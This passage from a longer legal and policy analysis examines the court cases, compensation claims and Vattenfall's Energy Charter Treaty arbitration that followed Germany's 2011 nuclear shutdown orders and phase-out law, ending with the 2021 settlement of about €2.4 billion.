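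The court held that the three-month stop was disproportionate. Even where there is a danger, an order may not go further than its purpose requires. The stated purpose was a safety review, and the RSK carried out the same review at the newer plants without an order to stop them. Biblis B was already down for maintenance during the first nine weeks of its order. The RSK delivered its report on 16 May, but the orders stayed in force until 18 June, after Hesse had asked in vain whether they were still needed.

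### What the federal court left open

The Kassel judges did not allow an appeal on points of law. Hesse asked the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig to admit one in each case, but both requests failed. *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*, a question about the cost of the litigation by Schmitt, Gremmels and other Social Democrats in the Hessian parliament, lists the two cases as 7 B 18.13 and 7 B 19.13. The order in the first is dated 20 December 2013.

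World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reported that the state had now been told it acted illegally. The refusal of leave to appeal did make the judgments final, but it decided much less than a ruling on the merits would have. Leave depends on reasons such as a legal question of general importance or a serious procedural error. If the lower court gave two independent grounds for its judgment, the losing party must show such a reason against both, because either ground alone would support the judgment.

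Hesse could not overturn the finding about the hearing, so the federal judges did not need to decide what counts as a danger under section 19(3). Gärditz's *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit* accordingly discusses the order as a case about the relevance of procedural errors. One higher state court has ruled on the old dispute over suspicion of danger, but without a federal decision its answer does not bind the others.

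Finke told the committee that a late hearing would have changed nothing, since the state would have lost on the substance anyway. That was probably true at the court in Kassel. At the federal court in Leipzig, however, only the second ground would have remained, and Hesse could have argued that the meaning of section 19(3) was a question of general importance, which it plainly was. Hesse might still have lost, but Germany would have had a federal ruling on how much a supervisor must know before it stops a reactor.

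### Whether the bar was too high

The objection to the judgment is that it leaves the supervisory authority unable to act when it most needs to. In the week after an accident abroad, nobody can say which feature of which plant is suspect. If the authority must find that out first, the reactors keep running in the meantime, which is what a provisional power is meant to prevent. On this view, the state should not carry the burden of uncertainty when the possible harm is a meltdown.

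As Ossenbühl and other jurists had warned, this argument has no clear limit, because a licence would protect its holder only for as long as the supervisor felt at ease. The authorities could instead have ordered inspections and extra generators, asked each owner for evidence within days, and stopped a plant whose answers were poor. Parliament could also have passed a law, as the opposition had offered to do in March 2011, and it would not have had to show a danger at each plant.

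There is also evidence that the authorities could have met the legal standard but chose not to try. The energy lawyer Peter Becker, who had taken part in several proceedings over earthquake safety at Biblis, argued this in an editorial for a German energy law journal, Becker (2013), *Editorial*. He wrote that the obvious reason for closing the old reactors was their poor protection against a terrorist flying an aircraft into them. Investigations of this risk, finished in 2002, had used Biblis B as a reference plant. In April 2008 the Federal Administrative Court had let residents challenge the licence of a waste store at the Brunsbüttel reactor, in Becker's reading because inadequate protection against such an attack creates a suspicion of danger. Yet the federal ministry and the states, which said they were examining scenarios not considered before, mentioned neither the studies nor the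 judgment.

Becker noticed that Hennenhöfer, who was responsible for the federal text, had sharply attacked the 2008 judgment in an article published in 2010. He asked whether the order had been designed to fail in court. He offered no evidence of intent, and haste explains most of what he observed. Citing the reactors' thin walls in March 2011 would also have been politically difficult, because the governing parties had known about them when they extended the reactors' lives in December 2010, and it would have invited the question of why they had done so.

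The aircraft argument might not have saved the orders either. It would have identified a specific defect at Biblis, which the Kassel judges found lacking. But the defect was already known, and it was unsettled whether section 19(3) allowed a supervisor to judge known facts more severely. The argument also didn't suit a three-month halt, because the walls would still be 60 centimetres thick in June. An authority that took the defect seriously would have had to require stronger walls or start to revoke the licence, and might then have owed compensation. A review that named no defect was easier to combine with a short halt, but the lack of a named defect made the halt unlawful.

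### The claims for damages

A company that claims damages for an unlawful order in the civil courts must show that officials were negligent and that their breach of duty caused the loss. Section 839(3) of the Civil Code, which decided two of the three cases, bars the claim if the company intentionally or negligently failed to use a legal remedy that could have averted the loss, such as challenging the order in court.

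Three utilities sued for damages in 2014. Vattenfall had no lost production to claim for from the three-month halt because its Brunsbüttel reactor had been idle since 2007.

| Claimant | Court | Reactors | Sum claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWE | Essen | Biblis A and B | €235 million | Dropped without a judgment on damages |
| EnBW | Bonn | Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1 | €261 million | Dismissed in April 2016 |
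| E.ON | Hanover | Unterweser, Isar 1 | About €380 million | Dismissed in July 2016 |

EnBW and E.ON had complied with their orders in March 2011 and never challenged them, and both courts held this against them. A suit filed at the time would have suspended the orders, as RWE's did, and the reactors could have kept running. The companies had instead let the loss occur and then sought damages from the state. The Kassel court had since found almost identical orders unlawful, but this did not help the companies, because the rule against recovering losses that a legal challenge could have prevented applies specifically to unlawful acts.

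The rule is harsh, but it stops people from accepting an official act, perhaps because protest would be unpopular, and claiming damages for it later. In March 2011 the utilities had strong commercial and political reasons not to protest, since the public was alarmed and the government was about to decide how much longer their other reactors could run. The courts did not let the companies keep the goodwill gained by complying and also recover their losses.

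The companies could make a serious argument that a suit would not have kept the reactors running, because the ministries would have ordered immediate enforcement the same day. Hesse's file supports this, since the reasons for such an order were ready on 31 March and a draft on 1 April. But an owner can ask the administrative court to restore the suit's suspensive effect, and the judges then briefly assess whether the order is likely to be lawful. Given the weaknesses that the Kassel court later found, such an application would have had good prospects. At the least, it would have put the question before a judge in April 2011, and a company that did not apply could hardly prove that applying would have been pointless.

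RWE had sued, so this objection did not defeat its claim, but the company faced others. The most serious concerned causation. Between 1 April and 17 June RWE had been free to run Biblis A but had kept it shut down, and it could cite only an announcement of enforcement as the reason. As Becker had observed, Biblis B was under overhaul at the time of the order, and the state maintained that the work had lasted until 18 June. RWE could reply that it had prolonged the overhaul only because the order left no reason to hurry, though the broken pump seal weakened that reply. The size of the claim was also disputable. At the experts' figure of €1 million a day, the lost production came to less than €120 million for the two units, roughly half of what RWE demanded.

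Hesse would have struggled to show that its officials had not been at fault, because they had raised legal doubts about the order with the ministry's leaders before sending it. The ministry could have said that it relied on the federal government's view of the law, but then it would have had to explain why it had not insisted on an instruction.

No court had to resolve these points, because the utilities agreed at the end of 2016 to drop their claims over the three-month halt. They gave up these and other lawsuits while negotiating a deal to pay about €24 billion for the state to take over their nuclear waste. EnBW and E.ON withdrew their appeals, and RWE dropped its suit in Essen. Hesse and the federal government never had to settle which of them would have paid. Other claims, arising from the closure law, continued until 2021.

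### An unlawful order that worked

Almost two years after the orders, the Kassel court found that the supervisor had lacked the power to stop the reactors. Parliament had closed Biblis permanently 18 months before the judgment, which it could do without a finding of danger. The judgment did not restore RWE's lapsed licence to produce power and could only open the way to damages. The orders had already achieved the government's aim of keeping the old reactors off while it decided what to do.

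This happened because each step had to last only until the next one was ready. The unlawful March orders had to hold for three months. No order was in force between 18 June and 6 August, but the reactors stayed off because their owners knew what the coming law contained. This makes a provisional measure hard to correct afterwards. The same was true of the 1979 halt, when Friends of the Earth got its hearing on Rancho Seco after the reactor was already running again.

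The halt could have failed, however, because German law gave the owners a way to challenge it while it was still in force. RWE sued but did not restart Biblis A. Had it begun to heat the reactor in April 2011, Hesse would have had to order immediate enforcement and defend its reasons before a judge within weeks, before the review was finished or the closure law written. If the state had lost, the other owners could have followed, and the government would have had to go to parliament early or let the reactors run through the summer. Four companies with large legal departments judged that winning such a case would harm them more than losing three months' production. The halt succeeded because of that judgment, and a government facing more stubborn owners could not count on them to reach the same one.

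## The Constitutional Court on compensation for the phase-out

The Kassel judgments and the claims for damages concerned three months of lost production, but the permanent closures under the 13th Amendment cost the owners far more. An administrative court cannot strike down a statute, so E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall went to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. The court heard their complaints on 15 and 16 March 2016 and ruled on 6 December. It upheld the phase-out but found that parliament should have compensated the owners on two points.

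None of the companies challenged the 2002 decision to end nuclear power. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) therefore compared the 2011 law with the earlier rules, which already limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. The owners could not claim compensation for the decades their plants might have run without any phase-out.

### Who could complain

A person or company can bring a constitutional complaint if a German law infringes their fundamental rights, but a public body generally cannot. The court has long held that the state cannot hold fundamental rights because it is bound by them, and it applies the same rule to companies in which the state owns more than half the shares. This probably explains why EnBW, the fourth large nuclear operator, stayed out of the case. *Der Atomausstieg ist verfassungskonform und lässt an den Kohleausstieg denken* (2016), a comment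 from the German solar energy society (DGS), noted that EnBW was publicly owned.

The Swedish state owned Vattenfall's German nuclear company through a chain of holding companies. Public bodies usually cannot bring constitutional complaints because they have a duty to protect fundamental rights. Sweden has no such duty in Germany, but that alone did not entitle Vattenfall to bring a complaint. The constitution protects property so that private people can pursue their own ends, and a company wholly owned by a state has no private people behind it.

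The judges relied on European law to allow the complaint by Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns. Vattenfall's Swedish parent had used its freedom under the EU treaties to set up a business in another member state, and state companies have this freedom too if they trade for profit. Without a constitutional complaint, Vattenfall would have been the only competitor with no defence against the law. E.ON and RWE could file complaints, and a company in German public ownership could rely on its government to defend its interests within the federal system. The judges called their solution an exception, and their headnote covers only companies owned by EU member states, so a state company from outside the EU would have a much weaker case.

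### Limiting property and taking it

Article 14 of the Basic Law distinguishes two kinds of interference with property. Its third paragraph allows the state to expropriate an owner for the public good, but only under a law that also regulates compensation. Its first paragraph allows parliament to define the content and limits of property, as it does whenever it restricts what owners may do with their land or machines. Owners normally receive no compensation for such restrictions.

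If the 13th Amendment had expropriated the owners, it would have been unconstitutional outright, because it contained no rule on compensation. According to Heiner Adamski's commentary on the case, the companies had taken this view of the phase-out since 2011.

The German text of the judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), sets out E.ON's argument that its property included its operating licences, its electricity volumes, its right under the Euratom treaty to use nuclear fuel, and its business as a whole. The volumes were its best example. They looked much like property in their own right because owners could transfer them between reactors and they could exist without a working plant. Parliament had even given RWE volumes for Mülheim-Kärlich, which had no operating licence.

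The judges did not accept this. An owner could transfer volumes only to another German reactor, normally a newer one, and the volumes were worthless without a reactor to produce the electricity. Because they helped to determine what a plant was worth, they were protected along with the plant. The licences did not count as property at all, because a licence lifts a prohibition on a dangerous activity, and its holder neither earns it by investment nor can freely sell it.

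The claim of expropriation also failed because nobody acquired the reactors, or the right to run them, in 2011. The judges held that the state expropriates only if it takes property from an owner and obtains it for itself or for somebody else, as when it takes a field to build a road. Earlier rulings had been inconsistent on this. The judges reasoned that when the state takes away something it does not want, the thing is usually a burden on the public, such as the proceeds of a crime, and the owner should not automatically be paid.

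An owner can fairly object that the loss is the same whoever ends up with the plant. The jurist Fritz Ossenbühl wanted to treat a large cut in permitted use as a "quantitative partial expropriation". The judges rejected this idea but partly met the objection. If a law removes specific property interests and nobody acquires them, parliament must examine with particular care whether the law is fair without compensation. Fairness depends partly on whether the owner is responsible for the reasons behind the law.

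Payment therefore depended on how heavy each loss was. Parliament could choose the remedy, but it was supposed to soften a burden through exceptions or transition periods before resorting to compensation. That compensation could be less than the full value of the loss. Owners had to challenge a law that burdened them excessively, rather than accept the burden and ask for compensation. The civil courts in Bonn and Hanover had applied a similar principle to the claims over the March orders.

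### A tighter phase-out without a new danger

The companies argued that the law was self-contradictory because parliament had reversed its decision of December 2010 although nobody had found a new danger. E.ON added that the Reactor Safety Commission had not cast doubt on the German plants, that an ethical argument could not replace a technical one, and that parliament had passed the law hastily without addressing these points.

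The judges wrote that by 2016 hardly anyone still thought Fukushima had revealed new or greater risks at German plants. But in their view parliament did not need such a finding to pass the 2011 law. Every reactor carries a residual risk even after its owner has taken all the required precautions. Under the law, Germans would live with this known risk for 12 fewer years and have less nuclear waste to dispose of. This helped protect life, health and the environment, as the constitution requires. Parliament also had no separate duty to investigate the facts or to give reasons for the law.

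The judges found that the phase-out law suited its purpose of reducing nuclear risk, even though reactors would keep running just across the border. They did not consider the security of the electricity supply in this test, because it was not part of that purpose. The test is easy to pass, since a law that closes reactors will always reduce the risk from reactors, whatever it does to the rest of the energy system.

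The judges gave public acceptance limited weight. They wrote that the government and parliament may react to "heightened fears amongst the population or a change in risk tolerance". They declined to say in general how far fear alone can justify a serious interference with fundamental rights, but said that such an interference needs weighty reasons based on risks that people can realistically recognise. A mere wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden change of policy that destroys protected investments.

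The law reduced a real risk, and nuclear accidents are very unlikely but could cause enormous damage. How much of such a risk to accept is largely a political question, which the court had assigned to parliament in its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar reactor. Parliament may therefore take into account an event that only makes people more aware of the risk.

The first condition restrains parliament less than it seems to, because every reactor carries some residual risk and parliament could have given the same justification for closing them in any year. The promises parliament had made to the owners limited it more, and they decided the three disputes over compensation.

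### The extra volumes of 2010

The largest claim was for the extra electricity volumes granted in December 2010, which came to more than 1,804 TWh. The judges held that the state owed nothing for them.

The owners had not earned these volumes, which Parliament had granted as a matter of energy policy, not in return for investments or because it thought the 2002 allowances unfairly small. The owners had also had little time to rely on the grant. The law appeared in the federal gazette on 13 December 2010, and the government announced the moratorium three months later. The judges thought this was too little time for the companies to have made lasting changes to their business to suit 12 more years of operation.

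### The unused volumes of 2002

The judges treated the older volumes differently, because those volumes compensated the owners for losing the open-ended right to run plants they had paid for. The government had also guaranteed, in the agreement behind the law, that the plants could run undisturbed for the remaining time.

The judges saw this as a transitional arrangement that parliament had made to protect the owners' expectations. Parliament could not cut it short just because its view of the risk had changed. It would have had to show that keeping the arrangement threatened serious harm to important public interests.

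The closing dates in the 2011 law left some owners without enough time to use up their 2002 electricity volumes. The judges asked the parties how much of these volumes each company could still use in its own reactors before they closed. The answers depended on how heavily the reactors would run. The table shows each company's spare capacity (+) or the electricity it could no longer produce (−), in TWh.

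| Forecast | E.ON | EnBW | RWE | Vattenfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWE, based on each plant's whole operating life | +38.0 | +9.6 | −42.1 | −46.7 |
| RWE, based on the years since 2000 | +43.1 | +9.0 | −37.8 | −46.3 |
| Federal government | +51.6 | +16.4 | −37.0 | −45.9 |
| Greenpeace, based on 2009 and 2010 | +48.8 | +12.4 | −35.8 | −45.9 |

Even the forecasts by the government and by an organisation that wanted the reactors closed left RWE and Vattenfall with large residual electricity volumes that they could not use, so the judges did not have to choose between the forecasts.

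Vattenfall's case shows how such a shortfall arises. When the law took effect, Krümmel still had 88.25 TWh and Brunsbüttel 11.00 TWh. Vattenfall owned half of Krümmel and two-thirds of Brunsbüttel, and E.ON owned the rest.

- Vattenfall's share of Krümmel: 88.25 × 1/2 = 44.12 TWh
- Vattenfall's share of Brunsbüttel: 11.00 × 2/3 = 7.33 TWh
- Together: 51.45 TWh

Of the reactors that stayed open, Vattenfall had a stake only in Brokdorf, where it owned 20 per cent. In RWE's first forecast, Vattenfall's share of Brokdorf could take only about 4.8 TWh, and 46.65 TWh remained unused. The unused amount was 30 per cent of what Vattenfall had received in 2002 and 66 per cent of what it still had at the end of 2010. It equalled roughly four and a half years of a large reactor's output.

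RWE's shortfall came from Mülheim-Kärlich, which still had an unused electricity allowance of 99.15 TWh. RWE's other reactors could absorb only about half of that. The loss was just 5 or 6 per cent of all the volumes RWE had received in 2002, but the judges considered four years of a reactor's output too much to take without compensation. They thought these volumes deserved particular protection because RWE had received them in a settlement.

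The judges did not think it reasonable to expect RWE and Vattenfall to rely on selling their unused volumes, because the buyers could largely have dictated the price. The two companies had 82 to 89 TWh to sell, while the only possible buyers, E.ON and EnBW, had spare capacity for 48 to 68 TWh, depending on the forecast.

The judges also objected that E.ON and EnBW could use up all their volumes with time to spare while other companies could not, and that nobody had given a good reason for the difference. The justification was especially weak for Krümmel, which got only 27.36 years although Parliament had wanted every reactor to reach about 32. The government argued that the owners were to blame for the reactor's long outages. The judges replied that the owners had no obligation to hurry before August 2011, because their volumes did not expire. Nobody named a specific safety defect at Krümmel,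 and the judges did not consider it enough that reactors of its series reported more incidents on average.

Parliament could have spared the two companies this loss with little burden on the public. The electricity they could no longer generate equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with about 262 years for all the volumes allocated in 2002. Parliament could even have avoided the loss without changing the final date of 2022, by arranging the plants' closing dates differently.

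### Investments between two dates

The third dispute concerned frustrated investments, meaning money that owners had spent in reliance on a law that parliament then reversed. Parliament could withdraw the 2010 volumes without paying for the lost electricity, but the judges held that it could not ignore what owners had spent to produce it. Parliament had encouraged owners to invest by deciding to extend the reactors' lives, and owners did not have to expect it to abandon that policy before the next election. E.ON said it had invested in Isar 1 and Unterweser because of the extension. RWE said that without the extension it would have closed Biblis A in mid-2011 and made no more upgrades.

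The judges protected these investments only if the owner had made them between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011. The governing parties had promised the extension in their coalition agreement a year before, and the bill had reached parliament that September, but anybody who invested because of the promise or the bill did so at their own risk. The judgment gives the October date, but the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), starts the period on 8 December 2010, the date of the finished act, which would have excluded anything an owner ordered in November.

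The period ended with the federal environment ministry's letter of 16 March 2011, the model for the states' shutdown orders. The Constitutional Court held that after that day no reactor owner could still count on the longer operating lives when deciding to invest. It ruled this way even though the letter did not change the law, the extra volumes remained valid until August, and the court in Kassel had since found Hesse's orders unlawful.

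A ministry's letter was enough to end an expectation that had taken a vote in parliament to create. This makes sense if the test is what a sensible investor would have believed. An owner who bought new equipment for an old reactor at the end of March 2011 was gambling, whether or not the government had chosen the right legal basis for its halt. The judges applied the letter's date to the newer reactors too, though the letter concerned only the oldest seven.

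Owners could not claim twice for the same loss. If parliament compensated a company for 2002 volumes it could not use, the company could not also recover the money it had invested to produce them.

### The amendment that never took effect

The judges declared the law incompatible with the constitution on these points but left it in force, including the closing dates, and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct it. Parliament could let some reactors run longer, make sure the companies could sell their volumes on reasonable terms, or compensate them. The judges ordered the government to refund a third of the legal costs of RWE and the Vattenfall side, and a quarter of E.ON's.

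The environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) published a draft amendment, *Entwurf eines Sechzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2018), in May 2018. The ministry conceded that longer operating lives could have reduced the cost to the federal budget, but it chose to pay compensation because longer lives would have conflicted with the aim of leaving nuclear power as soon as possible. For the unused volumes of 2002, the draft based the payment on the average market price of electricity from August 2011 to the end of 2022, less the expected cost of production and an allowance for the business risks that the owner no longer bore. Owners could not apply until the end of 2022, and they had to prove that they had seriously tried to sell their volumes "on appropriate terms". The ministry thought a total in the upper hundreds of millions of euros plausible, but it gave no estimate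 for the frustrated investments.

Parliament passed the 16th Amendment in summer 2018. Vattenfall and the companies that owned Krümmel and Brunsbüttel challenged it, and on 29 September 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held in *16th AtG Amendment* (2020) that it had never entered into force. Because EU law restricts government payments to companies, parliament had made the amendment take effect only once the European Commission approved the payments or stated "in a binding manner" that approval was not needed. The government never formally notified the Commission. The Commission's competition department had assumed in a letter of 4 July 2018 that no application was necessary, and the ministry announced on that basis that the amendment was in force.

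Under the Commission's own rules, such letters are informal and do not bind it. An EU court had said so about this letter in July 2019, in a separate case that Vattenfall brought. The German government argued that there was a practical need to accept an informal reply. The Constitutional Court answered that people must be able to tell when a law begins to apply, and that nobody could expect "binding" to include a letter that was expressly not binding. The government could have notified the Commission, as it had for the 2017 law on nuclear waste, which contained the same condition. Parliament could also have removed the condition.

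A formal notification would not have saved the amendment, because the judges found two faults in its rules on the 2002 volumes. *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), a press release from the Federal Constitutional Court, describes both. One was the duty to look for a buyer, because an owner could not know which terms the ministry would later consider appropriate. An owner that accepted a low offer might lose money, and one that refused it might receive no compensation.

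The other fault concerned Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, which Vattenfall owned jointly with E.ON. The amendment limited the compensation for Krümmel to half of the electricity volume that had not been produced or transferred, presumably to leave out E.ON's half. But if E.ON first moved its own half of the 88 TWh to another reactor, only 44 TWh would remain, and a literal reading would halve that again. Vattenfall would receive compensation for 22 TWh, half of its loss. The judges held that the rule was too vague and that parliament could not leave the companies to work it out among themselves, but they did not decide whether the literal reading was correct.

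The whole amendment had failed to take effect, including the compensation for frustrated investments. This also affected owners who had no part in the case, and it left both breaches the court had found in 2016 in place more than two years after the deadline. The judges told parliament to act as soon as possible but set no new date. The government and the companies agreed on the sums in 2021.

### What the companies had hoped for

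According to DGS, the three companies could have received about €19 billion for the withdrawal of the 2010 extension if they had won. That is roughly one cent per kilowatt-hour for the extension's 1,804 TWh. The judges allowed compensation for 82 to 89 TWh of the older volumes, less than a twentieth as much electricity. At the same rate, the companies would receive around €900 million, close to the ministry's 2018 estimate. The comparison is rough because the 1,804 TWh include EnBW's share, and EnBW was not part of the case.

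Barbara Hendricks, the environment minister, said on the day of the judgment that the companies' claims for billions were off the table (Bundesumweltministerium, *Hendricks*, 2016). That was true of the €19 billion, but the state still had to pay a substantial sum, which was not yet known.

Blätter, a political monthly, wrote that the utilities' many lawsuits were generally meant to win large sums of money, not to change the direction of nuclear policy. That may be true, but it is a weak reason to reject the claims, because the constitutional right to property exists partly to protect money, and the court's rules require an owner who wants compensation to challenge the law.

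The judges held that public subsidies do not cancel ownership, so decades of support for the industry did not rule out compensation for RWE and Vattenfall. The reactors concerned had stood idle for years, but Parliament had promised the companies the electricity volumes at issue in 2002, when it knew that Mülheim-Kärlich would never run again.

The owners' best complaint concerns the extra electricity volumes granted in 2010. They received no compensation for losing these volumes, partly because the law granting them had not been in force long enough to create lasting trust. By that reasoning, parliament owes less the sooner it withdraws a promise. Compensation for frustrated investments only partly corrects this, because it covers what the owners had already spent but not the profit they had expected.

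## Vattenfall's arbitration and the settlement of 2021

E.ON and RWE could challenge the closure law only in the German courts. Vattenfall also sued Germany before an international tribunal, and it pursued both routes for nine years.

### What the Energy Charter Treaty protects

Governments drew up the Energy Charter Treaty in the early 1990s, mainly to encourage Western companies to invest in the energy industries of the former Soviet bloc. Germany and Sweden both joined. Each member state promises a certain standard of treatment to investors from the other members, but not to its own. E.ON and RWE were German companies with reactors in Germany, so they could not bring a claim under the treaty. Vattenfall could, because its parent company was Swedish. The treaty also treats a local company under foreign control as a foreign investor, so four German companies in the group could join the claim,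 including the two that owned the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel reactors. Vattenfall's ownership by the Swedish state, which had nearly kept it out of the Constitutional Court, did not prevent it from using the treaty.

The treaty's most important protections in the case were in Articles 10 and 13. Article 10 requires "fair and equitable treatment", which the treaty does not define. Tribunals usually ask whether the state acted arbitrarily or destroyed expectations that it had created and the investor had relied on. Article 13 allows a state to expropriate an investor only for a public purpose, without discrimination, under due process of law and with prompt payment of the market value.

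Article 13 goes further than German property law. It covers measures equivalent in effect to expropriation, even if the state acquires nothing, so the Constitutional Court's reason for finding no expropriation would not have settled the question under the treaty. The treaty also requires compensation at full market value, whereas the court allowed parliament to pay less.

Article 26 lets an investor take a state directly to arbitration. Vattenfall chose the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body in Washington that administers such cases. The three arbitrators could order Germany to pay damages but could not strike down its laws, so the reactors would have stayed closed whatever they decided.

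### The claim over Krümmel and Brunsbüttel

Vattenfall filed its request for arbitration on 14 May 2012, and ICSID registered it as case ARB/12/12. The company regarded the closures as an expropriation of its nuclear plants (Global Arbitration News, *Vattenfall Tribunal Mitigates the Achmea Effect*, 2018). It reportedly claimed just under €4.7 billion (Greentech Media, *Germany settles nuclear phase-out legal disputes*). That is about €90 per megawatt-hour of Vattenfall's share of the two reactors' 2002 volumes, far more than the wholesale price of electricity at the time, so the claim must have included more than those volumes, presumably the 2010 extension and interest.

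Germany argued that the claim was inadmissible and in any case unfounded. In 2013 it sought an early dismissal, but the case continued. Little of the written argument on the merits became public, though the government had good reason to repeat before the tribunal in Washington the defence of the law that it was making before the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

The tribunal held a hearing on jurisdiction, merits and damages from 10 to 21 October 2016. By April 2021 the defence had cost Germany €25.5 million, the environment ministry told a Bundestag committee (BMU, 2021). Lawyers accounted for €10.7 million and forensic accountants for €8.8 million. The accountants' share suggests that much of the work went into estimating what the two idle reactors would have been worth, which would matter only if Germany had to pay damages.

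### Achmea and the fight over jurisdiction

On 6 March 2018, while Vattenfall and Germany were waiting for a decision, the European Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Slovakia and the Dutch insurer Achmea, which had won an arbitration award under an investment treaty between the Netherlands and the former Czechoslovakia. The court held that EU law did not allow the treaty's arbitration clause. Arbitrators may have to interpret EU law, but they cannot refer questions to the European Court because they are not a court of a member state, and national courts can review their awards only to a limited extent. Member states had promised in the EU treaties not to settle disputes about EU law in this way.

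On 4 April, Germany asked the tribunal to dismiss Vattenfall's whole claim on this ground. Every party to the case was based in the EU, and Germany argued that the European judges' reasoning applied equally to the Energy Charter Treaty. If so, Germany had never validly offered to arbitrate with a Swedish investor.

Germany made this argument late. ICSID's *Decision on the Achmea Issue* (2018) records that the European Commission had told the tribunal in 2015 that EU law ruled out such cases. Germany did not adopt the Commission's view then and only asked the arbitrators to examine it on their own initiative. It may have hesitated because investment treaties benefit German companies that invest abroad. Vattenfall argued that Germany had lost the right to object. Linklaters' *Vattenfall tribunal maintains jurisdiction over intra-EU Energy Charter Treaty claim against Germany* explains that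 the tribunal disagreed because the Achmea ruling was a new fact and because the tribunal could examine its own jurisdiction at any time.

The tribunal rejected the objection itself on 31 August 2018. Its reasoning had four main steps:

- Its jurisdiction depended on the Energy Charter Treaty and the ICSID Convention, so EU law did not govern the question.
- Article 26 covers disputes between a member state and an investor of another member state, and makes no exception for two EU countries. The treaty also lacks a "disconnection clause", which EU members have put into some other treaties so that only EU law applies among themselves.
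- The Achmea ruling concerned a treaty between two states, and the European judges had not mentioned the Energy Charter Treaty.
- Even if the two bodies of law conflicted, Article 16 of the treaty lets the investor keep whichever rule is more favourable.

This is a strong reading of the treaty's text, since the states could have excluded disputes within the EU and did not. But the decision could not settle what EU law allowed, and a court inside the EU would have to apply EU law if Vattenfall tried to collect an award there. CMS's *In the Aftermath of Achmea* noted that the decision might comfort investors but did not settle the issue in the long term. In January 2019 Germany and most other EU members declared that they considered such arbitrations incompatible with EU law.

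Germany tried twice to have the arbitrators disqualified and failed both times, in 2019 and 2020, according to the case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*. On 4 March 2021 the tribunal, which had not yet issued an award, ordered Vattenfall's side to hand over documents. The next day the government and the four utilities announced a settlement.

### The terms of the settlement

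The Constitutional Court had ruled in September 2020 that the 16th Amendment had never taken effect, so the government still had to correct the two constitutional faults in the closure law. The government expected any law it wrote alone to end up in court again, so this time it negotiated the compensation first. It put the agreed amounts into a contract, which the parties signed on 25 March 2021, and a bill for an 18th Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act.

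The Bundesrat's bill, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), puts the cost to the federal budget at €2,428,313,302, which the table breaks down in millions of euros.

| Company | Unusable volumes of 2002 | Frustrated investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | – | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
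| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

*Die Schlussrechnung*, a comment in the economics journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*, points out that only the investment payments in the second column compensate for parliament's reversal between December 2010 and summer 2011. EnBW, which had stayed out of the constitutional case, received the largest of these payments. The companies had applied for about €280 million for their investments and accepted roughly half.

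The payments for unusable volumes rest on a price of €33.22 per megawatt-hour. BMU described how officials and companies arrived at it. They took the electricity price that a typical plant owner would obtain by selling partly in advance and partly on the daily market, subtracted the costs of an actual operating reactor, and converted the yearly surpluses into a single present value. The price is before tax. At the assumed tax rate of 30 per cent, the owner keeps €23.25:

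33.22 × (1 − 0.30) = 23.25

An auditing firm found the method consistent and the result plausible. The price also covers any claim to interest for the ten years since the closures. Even so, the payments for volumes were more than twice the upper hundreds of millions of euros that the ministry had considered plausible in 2018.

The bill also set a fixed date for the law to take effect, 31 October 2021, rather than making this depend on the European Commission, the mistake that had caused the 16th Amendment to fail. It required the companies to repay the money with interest if the Commission or an EU court later found the payments to be unlawful state aid. Parliament passed the law that summer, and it took effect on the planned date.

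### How Vattenfall's €1.4 billion adds up

The contract, reproduced in the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), divides the two closed reactors' electricity volumes between Vattenfall and E.ON according to their shares in each plant. Vattenfall's part was 51.46 TWh. This division removed the ambiguity that the Constitutional Court had criticised in 2020.

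Vattenfall could use 3.1 TWh of this through its stake in Brokdorf. E.ON agreed to buy another 13 TWh for its own reactors. Nobody was expected to produce the remaining 35.36 TWh.

- Volumes that nobody would use: 35.36 million MWh × €33.22 = €1,174.5 million
- Top-up on the volumes sold to E.ON: 13 million MWh × €19.30 = €250.9 million
- Paid by the government: €1,425.4 million
- Paid by E.ON: 13 million MWh × €13.92 = €181.0 million
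- Vattenfall's total before tax: €1,606.4 million

E.ON would not pay more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour and Vattenfall would not sell at that price, so the government topped up the payment to €33.22. This saved the government €181 million compared with compensating those 13 TWh in full.

The payment was meant to put Vattenfall in the same position as E.ON and EnBW, which could earn the full profit from producing the electricity themselves. By that standard, €33.22 per megawatt-hour was the right price, even though E.ON, which had working reactors, had offered less than half as much for the production rights. E.ON had hardly any competitors as a buyer, and the Constitutional Court had already said that Vattenfall should not have to depend on such sales.

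### The proceedings that ended

In return the companies gave up their pending cases and almost every future claim over the accelerated phase-out. The contract names these proceedings:

- the ICSID arbitration;
- a suit by E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra against Vattenfall's companies in Hamburg, where the two sides had fallen out over the Krümmel volumes;
- two suits against the federal government in the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia, one by PreussenElektra and one by Vattenfall's companies;
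- a case in the Cologne administrative court that a law firm had brought on Vattenfall's side;
- Vattenfall's complaint to the European Commission.

Each side paid its own costs, and Vattenfall and Germany split the tribunal's costs. The parties did not resolve whether EU law forbids arbitration between an EU state and an EU investor. The contract records Germany's view that it does and notes that the companies do not share this view. Vattenfall nevertheless waived any treaty claim over the settlement, and would have to repay its compensation with interest if it broke that promise.

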